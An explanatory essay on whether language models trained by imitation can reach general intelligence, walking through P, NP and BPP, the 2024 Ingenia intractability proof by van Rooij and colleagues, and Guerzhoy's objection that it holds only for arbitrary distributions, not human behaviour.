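# Can machine learning by imitation reach general intelligence? The computational-complexity arguments and the evidence

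## What do learning by imitation, general intelligence and NP-hard mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out by learning to predict human-written text. Some researchers think that scaling this up with larger models and more computing will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle the open range of problems people handle. Others think it cannot, and a few of them claim to have proved this mathematically. For example, the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning human-like behaviour from examples is NP-hard, a technical term for a kind of computational difficulty. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) replies in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that their proof establishes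 a different statement from the one they announce, and much of the dispute is about what the terms mean.

### Predicting the next token

Learning by imitation means adjusting a model so that its outputs match recorded examples. A language model's examples are stretches of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training changes the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, to lower the average penalty, called the loss.

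Suppose the model gives the four tokens of "The sky is blue" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.4 and 0.5, in order. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 2.30, 3.91, 0.92 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 1.96. If training raises the probability of "blue" to 0.8, the last penalty drops to 0.22 and the loss to 1.84.

This training is imitation because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose people follow "The sky is" with "blue" 70% of the time and "grey" 30% of the time. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76, even though "blue" is the more common word. The loss has no term for truth or quality, so a model minimizes it by reproducing the distribution of what people write, including their mistakes.

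Reaching a low loss can still require more than memorizing text. To give high probability to the right token after "37 × 43 =", a model must either have stored the product or be able to work it out, and no collection of text lists every product. The optimists' central argument is that, past some point, the most efficient way to predict what people write may be to acquire the abilities they used to write it.

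Developers also train current systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. The model's steps need not match anything a person recorded.

### Likeness, results and explanation

It is easy to confuse three goals when arguing about imitation: behaving like people, matching what people achieve, and explaining how people think. For example, most people who try to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads get the answer wrong, so a system that behaved like people would make similar mistakes. A pocket calculator gets the answer right. It does better than people on this task, but it doesn't behave like a person or help explain how people do mental arithmetic.

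Even a perfect likeness does not explain how the original works. Van Rooij and colleagues use sorting as an example. Bubble sort and insertion sort are different procedures that turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered one, so an observer who sees only the lists cannot tell which procedure ran. They quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1983 that the field had two goals: getting computers to do smart things for people, and simulating human beings to find out how they work.

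Their paper often treats likeness and results as one target, which it calls "human-like or human-level". However, its formal problem tests likeness, because it counts a learned program as successful when the program picks behaviours that people might show in a given situation. They describe general intelligence as the ability to apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems. For example, a person can play chess, work out why an opponent has stormed out of the room, and later put the scene into a novel. That description doesn't require human errors or habits, so a theorem about likeness would need a further argument before it counted against a machine that solved the same range of problems by its own methods.

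The sceptics' critics face a similar difficulty. Guerzhoy concedes that "human-level language generation" is hard to formalise, and suggests the Turing test as one possible standard. In that test, judges try to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. But this also measures how closely the machine resembles a person, so a machine could fail by multiplying numbers better than people can.

### P, NP and satisfiability

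Complexity theory studies how the time a computation needs grows with the size of its input, n. Theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

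The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance of SAT is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Setting x true, y false and z true satisfies all three bracketed clauses, as anyone can check by reading the line once. Finding such an assignment is harder. The obvious method is to try every combination, of which there are 8 for three variables and 2ⁿ for n variables. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion assignments every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Adding one more variable raises n³ by 3% and doubles 2ⁿ.

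A reduction is a procedure that would solve one problem by using a solver for another. For example, SAT reduces to a puzzle about dots and lines. The puzzle has one dot for each entry in each clause, which gives six dots for the formula above. A line joins two dots if they belong to the same clause or contradict each other, as "y" and "not y" do. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when one can choose three dots, as many as there are clauses, with no line between any two of them, because such a choice takes one entry from every clause and never requires a variable to be both true and false. Drawing the picture is quick because it only requires comparing each pair of dots. A fast method for the puzzle would therefore give a fast method for SAT, so if SAT has no fast method, neither does the puzzle.

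To show that a new problem is hard, one must reduce a problem already known to be hard to the new one. The reverse reduction, from the new problem to SAT, would show only that the new problem is no harder than SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-hard, and in 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to extend the result to a list of 21 problems. (A problem that is NP-hard and also in NP is called NP-complete.) A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. The 2024 argument about human-like AI also uses a reduction, from a decision problem to learning, and relies on earlier work for the hardness of the decision problem.

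### What remains unproven

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe they do. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved. What is known about an individual problem's class can change. Testing whether a number is prime had been known to lie in NP since the mid-1970s, and in 2002 three researchers in Kanpur showed that it also lies in P, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

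The figure of 2ⁿ is for exhaustive search, and better methods are faster. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed a large improvement for 3-SAT, the version in which each clause has three entries. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm runs in subexponential time, which would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999. Independent researchers had not yet verified the proofs when NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* appeared that month.

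Even a correct proof would leave P versus NP open, because subexponential growth can still be faster than any polynomial. As an illustration, 2 to the power √n is only 1,024 at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 it is 1.3 × 10³⁰, while n³ is 10¹². In November Anthropic also published a claimed proof about VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. The paper states that it does not resolve P versus NP, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

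Learning programs draw random samples and usually start from random settings, so analysing them requires one more class, BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time). BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program with access to coin flips can answer correctly with probability at least two thirds on every input. Repeating the program and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer. With 101 independent runs, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times. Everything in P is also in BPP. A proof that no randomised method can learn something efficiently therefore usually depends on the assumption that some problems in NP lie outside BPP. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, and Guerzhoy points out that both are widely believed and unproven.

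### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves *every* instance of SAT, but most instances, or the ones people care about, may still be easy. Average-case analysis measures how hard a typical input is when inputs are drawn from a given probability distribution. Random SAT formulas with few clauses per variable are usually easy because so many assignments satisfy them that simple procedures find one. Encryption, however, requires a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen key.

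Single instances of an NP-hard problem can also be solved with enough effort. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, and its yes-or-no version, which asks whether there is a trip no longer than a given length, is NP-complete. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. The proof settled that instance but did not provide a fast method for the general problem.

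Guerzhoy finds that sceptical arguments about language models often fail because they cite worst-case results when the question is about the average case. A theorem about the hardest possible source of data may not apply to human behaviour, which is one particular source.

He also makes a more speculative argument. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Intractability concerns how the computation required grows as n increases without bound, whereas evolution produced one species at one fixed level of complexity, over billions of years. The existence of people is no more evidence that P = NP than the Swedish tour was. But sceptics make the same mistake if they treat a theorem about unlimited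 growth as a forecast about one particular machine.

### The two costs of learning

A learner needs enough examples to single out a good rule and enough computation to find it. The number of examples needed is called the sample complexity. The number of examples and the amount of computation can differ enormously.

Suppose some rule that can be written in 1,000 bits answers every case correctly. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules of that length. A bad rule, one that errs on more than 1% of cases, has less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of agreeing with m examples drawn independently at random. Multiplying this by the number of rules gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one bad rule agrees with all the examples. With 70,000 examples, that chance is below one in ten thousand. A learner that finds a rule consistent with all 70,000 can therefore be confident that the rule will err on at most 1% of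 new cases from the same source. The sample complexity is modest because it grows with the length of the rule rather than the far larger number of possible rules.

Even with enough data, finding a rule consistent with it can take too much computation. Trying the candidates one by one could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits, and for some families of rules no shortcut is known.

The data and computing needed to learn a rule are separate from the computing needed to run it. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the program behind human behaviour may run in polynomial time, and place the difficulty in finding such a program from samples. Guerzhoy distinguishes the claim that human-level language is intractable for any computer from the claim that a computer could produce it but could not learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. He mentions only data, but a learner can also fail for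 lack of computing power. He finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments come down to the claim about learning, including some that seem to be about what a neural network could represent.

### Inductive bias

Examples alone never determine what a learner should answer in a new case. Van Rooij and colleagues observe, about theories of the mind, that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations. The same applies to machines. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, on the rule 2n. But the rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, because the added product is zero for the first four terms, and its fifth term is 34.

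The learner's choice depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same examples. A learner that prefers simpler formulas answers 10. The calculation with 1,000-bit rules also relied on a bias, because it considered only short rules and assumed that one of them was correct. In practice, the bias comes from the model's design and the way training adjusts the model. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so what it learns about an edge in one corner carries over to the other corners. This helps with photographs, where objects can appear anywhere. It would hinder learning a task that depended on treating each position differently, and the learner would need more examples to overcome it.

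## How does the 2024 proof that learning human-like AI is intractable work?

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues covers every method of learning from examples, whatever its inductive bias. They argue by contradiction, supposing that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists and showing that it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a decision problem that earlier work had proved NP-hard. They conclude that no such method exists, and call this result the Ingenia theorem.

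Van Rooij and colleagues released a preprint in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in September 2024. In the abstract, they announce a proof that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable", but the theorem concerns only learning from samples. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine for Dutch studies, reports a talk in which van Rooij made the more careful claim that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Samples are not the only conceivable source of information about the mind, so the theorem would not apply to an engineer who wrote a human-like program by hand or copied one from a detailed brain scan.

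### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia is a fictional engineer who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can sample from a distribution D of what people might do in different situations, and has to turn the samples into a program whose behavior roughly matches D.

Van Rooij and colleagues make this job as easy as they can. The samples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including those not yet invented. The method may fail most of the time, and when it succeeds, its program only has to do slightly better than random guessing. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, which makes whatever people's brains compute a program that produces D.

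Real engineers work under worse conditions than the proof assumes. They train on internet text that has often lost its context, and they don't know exactly who produced each piece or what prompted it. The authors therefore treat their result as a lower bound, reasoning that if the task is intractable under ideal conditions, the messier real task must be at least as hard. This inference is sound as long as none of the changes made to formalize the real task makes it harder.

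### AI-by-Learning in symbols

Ingenia observes pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones. Each situation has n bits, so a larger n allows more complicated situations. All behaviours have the same fixed length. The set B contains every possible behaviour, and for each situation s, the smaller set Bₛ contains those that people might show in s.

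Suppose each behaviour is encoded in three bits, so there are eight possible behaviours, and people might show two of them in any situation. When a colleague says good morning, for example, the two might be answering and nodding. A program that chose at random would pick a human behaviour 2/8 = 25% of the time, which is the chance level, |Bₛ|/|B|.

The problem called AI-by-Learning gives Ingenia a number K and a way of sampling from D. The task is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that satisfies

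Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A picks a behaviour people might show in a situation s drawn from D. On the right, ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat chance. The method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n) or more, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, a method passes in the example when one attempt in ten yields a program that picks a human behaviour 30% of the time.

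Ingenia may choose any non-negligible ε(n) and δ(n), meaning that they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. A margin of 1/n² is acceptable, even though it is only one in a million at n = 1,000, but a margin of 1/2ⁿ shrinks too fast.

This standard is much lower than the one used in language-model training, which rewards a model for matching how often people write each word. In AI-by-Learning, a program completing "The sky is" would succeed with either "blue" or "grey", even if it chose the rarer word every time.

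K is the amount of memory Ingenia has for storing a program. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines, which excludes languages too weak to describe human behaviour. Ingenia also considers only programs that run in polynomial time. Without this restriction, a critic could say that the search is hard only because testing slow programs takes so long.

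### Perfect-vs-Chance

The decision problem in the proof is about strings with labels. The solver receives a number k and can draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y, its label, is a single bit. The solver also has a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k gives the right label every time.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, gives the right label with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

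The problem is to decide which case holds. Here δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the δ(n) in AI-by-Learning. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the extra term is about 10⁻¹⁹, so in the second case no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

Van Rooij and colleagues concede that this problem is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human cognition. They also concede that it looks easy, since a perfect rule is so different from no usable rule at all. Small cases are easy. Suppose the samples are 1010 with label 0, 1000 with label 1, 0110 with label 1, and 0101 with label 0. One rule that fits is to answer 1 if exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. Four positions have only 16 possible subsets, so anyone can find this rule by trying them all, but n positions have 2ⁿ.

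The hardness result comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). Three decades earlier, the theoretical computer scientist Ker-I Ko had asked how hard it is to learn efficient programs. Ko also showed that no "relativizing" proof could establish NP-hardness, which ruled out most standard techniques. A relativizing proof is one that would still work if every program could consult the same imaginary oracle. Hirahara found a non-relativizing proof. It relies partly on the fact that a random function has no description much shorter than a full list of its values, so a small program cannot contain many such functions. Labels can therefore be encrypted with random functions so that a small program cannot decode them.

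Hirahara's theorem is slightly stronger than the proof about AI requires. In the second case, it rules out even programs that are longer than the limit by a factor that grows with n, though more slowly than any fixed power of n. The theorem also holds even when the solver receives a complete description of the circuit that generates the samples. A method that needed only samples could use the circuit to produce them, so the problem is no easier without the description.

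Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable if some problem in NP lies outside BPP. The assumption involves BPP because Hirahara's reduction from NP problems uses random choices. A fast randomised method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore give one for every problem in NP, which would put all of NP inside BPP. Van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance "provably intractable", but Hirahara proved only that it is NP-hard. Concluding that it is intractable requires the unproven assumption about BPP, and the Ingenia theorem depends on the same assumption.

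### Turning a learner into a solver

Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. To use it on Perfect-vs-Chance, treat every string x as a situation and its label y as the one behaviour that people would show. There are two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, so chance level is 1/2. Set K equal to k. The solver then proceeds as follows:

1. Run M on samples from D to get a program A.
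2. Draw new samples and count how often A gives the right label.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beat chance, and "chance" if it did not.

The second step must use new samples because a program that stored the strings it saw during learning, along with their labels, would score 100% on those strings without being able to label any others.

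If a perfect program exists, the conditions for M's success hold, so each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε(n). After enough runs, M will almost certainly have produced at least one such program, and the test will detect it. If no program of size k beats chance, M cannot produce one. M might then return something useless or never stop, but the solver can stop it after its normal running time and discard any program that is too long, and the remaining programs will score about 50%.

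Every step takes polynomial time if M does, so a fast M would give a fast randomised solver for Perfect-vs-Chance. However, the strings in that problem can come from any source that an efficient program can sample, and need not resemble human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof therefore requires a learner that works "regardless of the distribution", as its appendix states, while Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour.

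### The reduction with numbers

If δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, and a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a 10% chance of finding a program that is right at least 55% of the time. The chance that 44 runs all fail is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.97%. For 43 runs the bound is 1.08%, so 44 is the smallest number of runs that guarantees at least a 99% chance of one or more successes.

The test has to separate programs that are right 55% of the time from those that are right 50% of the time. A natural cut-off is 52.5%, halfway between. A program's score can differ from its true accuracy by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how likely a difference of a given size is. For N independent samples, the chance that the score exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by t or more. With t = 0.025 and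 N = 6,712, the limit is about 0.000227, or 1 in 4,400.

In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, all 44 programs do no better than coin tosses, and the solver errs if any of them passes the cut-off. The probability of this is at most 44 × 0.000227, or just under 1%. In the first case, the solver errs if no run succeeds or if the successful program has an unlucky test, with a total probability of at most 0.99% (0.97% + 0.02%). So 44 runs, each followed by a test on about 6,700 new samples, give the right answer at least 99% of the time in both cases. The tests use about 295,000 samples in total. Similar checks are common in complexity theory. For example, a reduction in *Beyond Natural Proofs* (2019), a paper on the limits of circuits, also runs a learner, tests its output on random samples and bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality.

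The method still works when the margins shrink with n. Suppose both δ and ε are 1/n. At n = 1,000, the solver needs 4,603 runs and about 26 million test samples per run. The total, about 1.2 × 10¹¹ samples, grows only slightly faster than n³, so the solver still runs in polynomial time. Detecting a margin of 10⁻¹⁹ would take more than 10³⁸ samples, which is why the definition of AI-by-Learning excludes negligible margins.

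The low bar makes the theorem stronger. Assuming that some problem in NP lies outside BPP, no fast method can reliably find a program that is right even 55% of the time. In the hard cases of the proof, the labels are perfectly consistent, and a small program that reproduces all of them may exist. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on people being inconsistent or on a good imitation having to get many details right.

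### The limit on program size

Hirahara notes that the perfect programs in his theorem compute linear functions. Such a function, like the rule in the four-bit example, answers 1 if an odd number of chosen positions contain a 1. Finding *some* linear function that fits the samples is easy, because each sample gives an equation about which positions count, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, solves n equations in roughly n³ steps. It is much harder to decide whether a small program can fit the samples. A program can be small if its set of positions has a short description, such as "every third position", but an arbitrary set drawn from a million positions takes about a million bits to write down.

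The hardness in the Ingenia theorem therefore depends heavily on K. In Hirahara's hard cases, K is too small for a program that lists the positions, which would take about n bits. If K allowed such a list, Gaussian elimination would find a rule that fits the samples. Because there are only 2ⁿ linear functions, a number of samples proportional to n would be enough to ensure that the rule also worked on new strings. Data that no fast learner can learn under a tight memory limit would then be easy to learn.

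Van Rooij and colleagues do consider larger limits, noting that Ingenia can buy more memory and that engineers who expect to reach AGI by machine learning assume their approach will keep working as K grows. But a larger K does not by itself make learning harder. The proof draws its hard cases from problems in which K is small compared with n, while for neural networks K is usually much larger than n. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits to store at eight bits per character, whereas a network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits. Such a network could store a list of positions using only a tiny fraction of its capacity.

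Learning may still be hard for large networks. Hirahara points out that it can be hard even without a limit on program size, under the kind of assumptions that cryptography relies on. In 2022 it was still open whether learning without such a limit is NP-hard, and Hirahara describes a fundamental obstacle to proving that it is. A version of the Ingenia theorem for large models could perhaps start from a cryptographic assumption instead, but it would be a different theorem and need a different proof.

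### Inevitability and "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues draw several conclusions from the theorem, the first being that AGI is not inevitable. They describe building a human-like AI as a search through a space of possible programs. Anyone who says the search is bound to succeed in practice, they argue, needs a tractable procedure that provably finds such a program, and the theorem shows that none exists.

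This is a reasonable argument against a guarantee of success. But most people who expect AGI don't claim a guarantee, and predictions about technology can be correct without one. For example, researchers found and verified the shortest tour of Sweden even though nobody had a polynomial-time method for the travelling salesman problem.

The authors also make a stronger claim, that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. This does not follow from the theorem, because NP-hardness does not provide a probability or a date, and the theorem does not specify the value of n at which the task stops being feasible. The authors accept that the task may be feasible for "trivially simple situations", but say that situations of human-level complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and an astronomical number of samples. The claim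 about samples does not follow either. As the calculation with 1,000-bit rules showed, the number of samples needed to identify a good program grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, so if the theorem applies, computing time is the resource that must grow explosively.

Engineers build existing AI systems with procedures that finish in a feasible time, or with longer procedures that they cut short. Neither kind solves an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues infer that every such system is a "decoy", which seems human-like but fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They say that present systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem, and that future ones will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve. They think the systems look better than this because people test them too leniently, and they cite studies in which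 an apparent likeness to humans disappeared under stricter tests.

A program can fail in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ situations of 100 bits, so a program that failed in only 0.1% of them would fail in about 10²⁷. The formal definition also weights each situation by how often D produces it, so failures in rare situations count for very little. The theorem's standard is only slightly better than chance. A language model that continues "The sky is" with "blue" has picked something a person might write, which a random choice from its tens of thousands of tokens would seldom do. Strict tests can show that a model differs from people in important ways, but that is far from showing that it does no better than chance on ordinary text.

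### Building cognition piece by piece

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building one ability at a time, such as perception first and language and reasoning later, does not avoid the theorem. They say these abilities are already general, because people can perceive, talk about and reason about an unlimited range of situations, so learning human language alone is as hard as learning human behaviour as a whole. They also give a proof by contradiction. If one could build approximate models of all the parts in polynomial time and also assemble them in polynomial time, then doing both would build the whole in polynomial time, which the theorem excludes.

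The second argument is valid if the theorem applies to human behaviour, but it shows only that learning the parts and assembling them cannot both be tractable. The assembly alone might be intractable, in which case engineers could still build useful models of individual abilities. Ruling this out requires the first reply, that each substantial ability is as open-ended as the mind itself. That seems plausible for language, since people can talk about anything, but it is less clear for some parts of perception, such as recognising a familiar face.

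### What the theorem does for cognitive science

The paper's main target is a view in cognitive science that van Rooij and colleagues call makeism. Makeists believe that building a mind would be enough to explain it, and some also believe that nothing else could. All makeists assume that building a mind is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues use the Ingenia theorem to reject this assumption, but they still think cognitive scientists should describe mental abilities as computational problems. For example, a psychologist can ask whether a theory of decision-making requires people to solve an intractable problem, and revise the theory if it does, without building a machine that makes decisions.

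Early AI researchers such as Herbert Simon expected machines to handle the full range of human problems within a "visible future", and when this did not happen, many moved on. The 2024 paper suggests that, given its theorem, this is not surprising. But Simon's General Problem Solver and similar programs of the time were written by hand rather than learned from samples of human behaviour, so a theorem about learning from samples cannot explain why they fell short.

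The case against makeism does not depend entirely on the theorem. The paper's point about sorting, that a perfect likeness does not explain the original, would hold even if AI-by-Learning were tractable.

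## Does the proof apply to learning from human data?

Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from one source of data, human behaviour, but the method in the proof has to learn from any source that an efficient program can sample. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, argues that the proof confuses these two requirements because it uses the letter D for both kinds of source. The critique has circulated under slightly different titles, and Guerzhoy's later taxonomy of sceptical arguments lists it as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the proof.

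### Two meanings of D

In Ingenia's task, D describes what people might do, but in the reduction the method M has to learn from labelled strings that need not resemble human behaviour. If M is only a method for learning from people, there is no reason to expect it to learn from these strings. Guerzhoy thinks that a method able to learn human behaviour, if one exists, would probably fail on arbitrary strings.

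He concludes that the proof works if D can be any distribution, but that "AI-by-Learning" is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning a function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are not learnable. The name fits if D is the distribution of human behaviour, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that version of the problem.

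The two claims differ in their quantifiers, the words "every" and "there is". Write H for the distribution of human behaviour.

| | What the proof supports | What the paper announces |
|---|---|---|
| In words | No fast method succeeds on every distribution. | No fast method succeeds on the human distribution. |
| With quantifiers | For every fast method M, there is a distribution D on which M fails. | For every fast method M, M fails on H. |
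| If one fast method succeeded on H | The claim could still be true. | The claim would be false. |

The first claim also depends on the assumption that some problem in NP lies outside BPP. If an efficient program can sample the distribution H, the second claim implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. Similarly, no key opens every lock, because a locksmith can always make a lock that defeats a given key, but some key may still open your front door.

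Different methods can also fail on different distributions. Gaussian elimination easily learns linear functions when memory is plentiful, but it is useless for recognising cats in photographs. A convolutional network can learn to recognise cats, but it usually does badly on linear functions that depend on many positions.

Read literally, the second claim is false under the paper's own assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program of acceptable size produces human-like behaviour. If the same program works for situations of every length, then a method that ignores its samples and prints that program is fast and always succeeds. Nobody can write this method down, because nobody knows the program, but a proof of intractability has to rule out every method, including unknown ones.

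The same problem arises for any single target. For example, a program can quickly print a stored copy of the shortest tour of Sweden, even though the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard in general. Complexity theory avoids this by studying families of problems. A theorem about learning human behaviour would therefore need a family of distributions that people might have produced, and a learner that must work out from samples which distribution they came from.

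### Replacing people with photographs

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. If the situations in the proof are photographs and the behaviours are labels, every step works as well as it did for human-like AI, because no step uses a fact about people. The conclusion is then that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable.

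But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a convolutional network to do this in 2012. On the best-known version of the task, which has 1,000 categories, the network's first guess was right more than half the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the same network as an example of how large a model can be.

Success on ImageNet can't settle how difficulty grows with n, because ImageNet is a finite collection. This is a better defense of the proof than saying that classifying photographs is a narrow task while human thought is open-ended. The proof never uses open-endedness, and its decision problem has only two labels, far fewer than ImageNet has.

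That reply doesn't apply to an easier task. Suppose the label is 1 if a picture's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is above 128, and 0 otherwise. A learner designed for rules of this kind can try all 256 whole-number cut-offs and keep one that fits the samples. By the same calculation as for 1,000-bit rules, 1,100 samples leave less than a 0.5% chance that the chosen cut-off mislabels more than 1% of new pictures. Larger pictures take longer to read, but they don't require more cut-offs or more samples. The task is therefore provably tractable, but substituting it into the proof would imply that it is intractable.

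The error is to assume that a special case must be as hard as the general problem. Satisfiability provides a well-known counterexample. In 2-SAT, every clause has two entries, as in this formula from earlier:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

When a clause has only two entries, making one false forces the other to be true. If x is true, the second clause forces z to be true, and the third then forces y to be false, which satisfies the formula. In general, a solver can pick a value for one variable and follow the forced choices. If those choices lead to a contradiction, it tries the other value, and if that also fails, the formula has no solution. If a value causes no contradiction, the solver can keep it and everything it forced without ever returning to those variables, so the procedure takes polynomial time.

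SAT is NP-hard, but 2-SAT, a special case of it, is tractable. Learning from human behaviour could likewise be a tractable special case of learning from arbitrary data, though the substitution argument doesn't rule out that it is intractable. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that AGI through learning is possible.

### What the authors could reply

Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can hold if D is arbitrary, so the dispute is about what the theorem implies. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to him. In a separate paper about traps in reasoning about AI, van Rooij and Guest describe AI systems as decoys and write that they "cannot scale". That claim restates the conclusion and doesn't answer the objection about D.

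One possible defence is that human behaviour is a sampleable distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) describes a stronger hypothesis, the "P-Cognition thesis", which holds that human cognitive capacities are computable in polynomial time. If this is true, and an efficient program could also generate the situations people face, then the human distribution belongs to the class the theorem covers. But brightness labels can belong to the same class, and they are easy to learn. So even if human behaviour belongs to the class, the theorem shows only that it might be hard to learn.

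Another defence of the worst-case definition is that Ingenia doesn't know D in advance, so perhaps its method should have to work whatever D turns out to be. This is the strongest defence, and it would be convincing if Ingenia knew nothing about people. But engineers know a great deal about people, and they can try several methods and keep the one that works best. The builders of image classifiers didn't know the exact rule connecting pixels to labels either. They succeeded by choosing a method suited to photographs, without needing one that worked on every possible labelling.

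Defenders of the proof can also challenge their critics to present an algorithm that works. This is fair when the critic claims that AGI is inevitable, which Guerzhoy agrees nobody has proved. But someone who only disputes the proof doesn't need an algorithm, because one may exist even if nobody has found it. For example, nobody could present a polynomial-time test for prime numbers until one was found in 2002.

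### Defining the human distribution

Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured. This answers a possible repair of the proof, which holds that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary and so hardness for arbitrary distributions carries over. Natural images, for instance, have a hierarchical structure, and chess moves follow the rules of chess. There are 4,032 ways to choose a starting square and a different finishing square on a chessboard, and an arbitrary distribution could pair the opening position with any of them. Only 20 are legal first moves, so the rules exclude more than 99% of the possibilities.

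A proper repair of the proof would reduce a hard problem to learning from human behaviour specifically. The reduction from SAT to a puzzle turned each clause into dots and lines. This one would have to turn each instance of Perfect-vs-Chance into situations and what people do in them. Proving that it works would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, but the 2024 paper describes the human distribution only informally. Guerzhoy suggests that one could perhaps check such a reduction empirically, but the result would then depend on psychology as well as mathematics.

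The definition would have to be broad enough that no method could have the answer built in. For example, it might include every language a human community could speak, or every set of customs it could adopt. It would also have to exclude distributions that no human population would produce. Drawing this boundary would require knowing much more about the mind than anyone does now.

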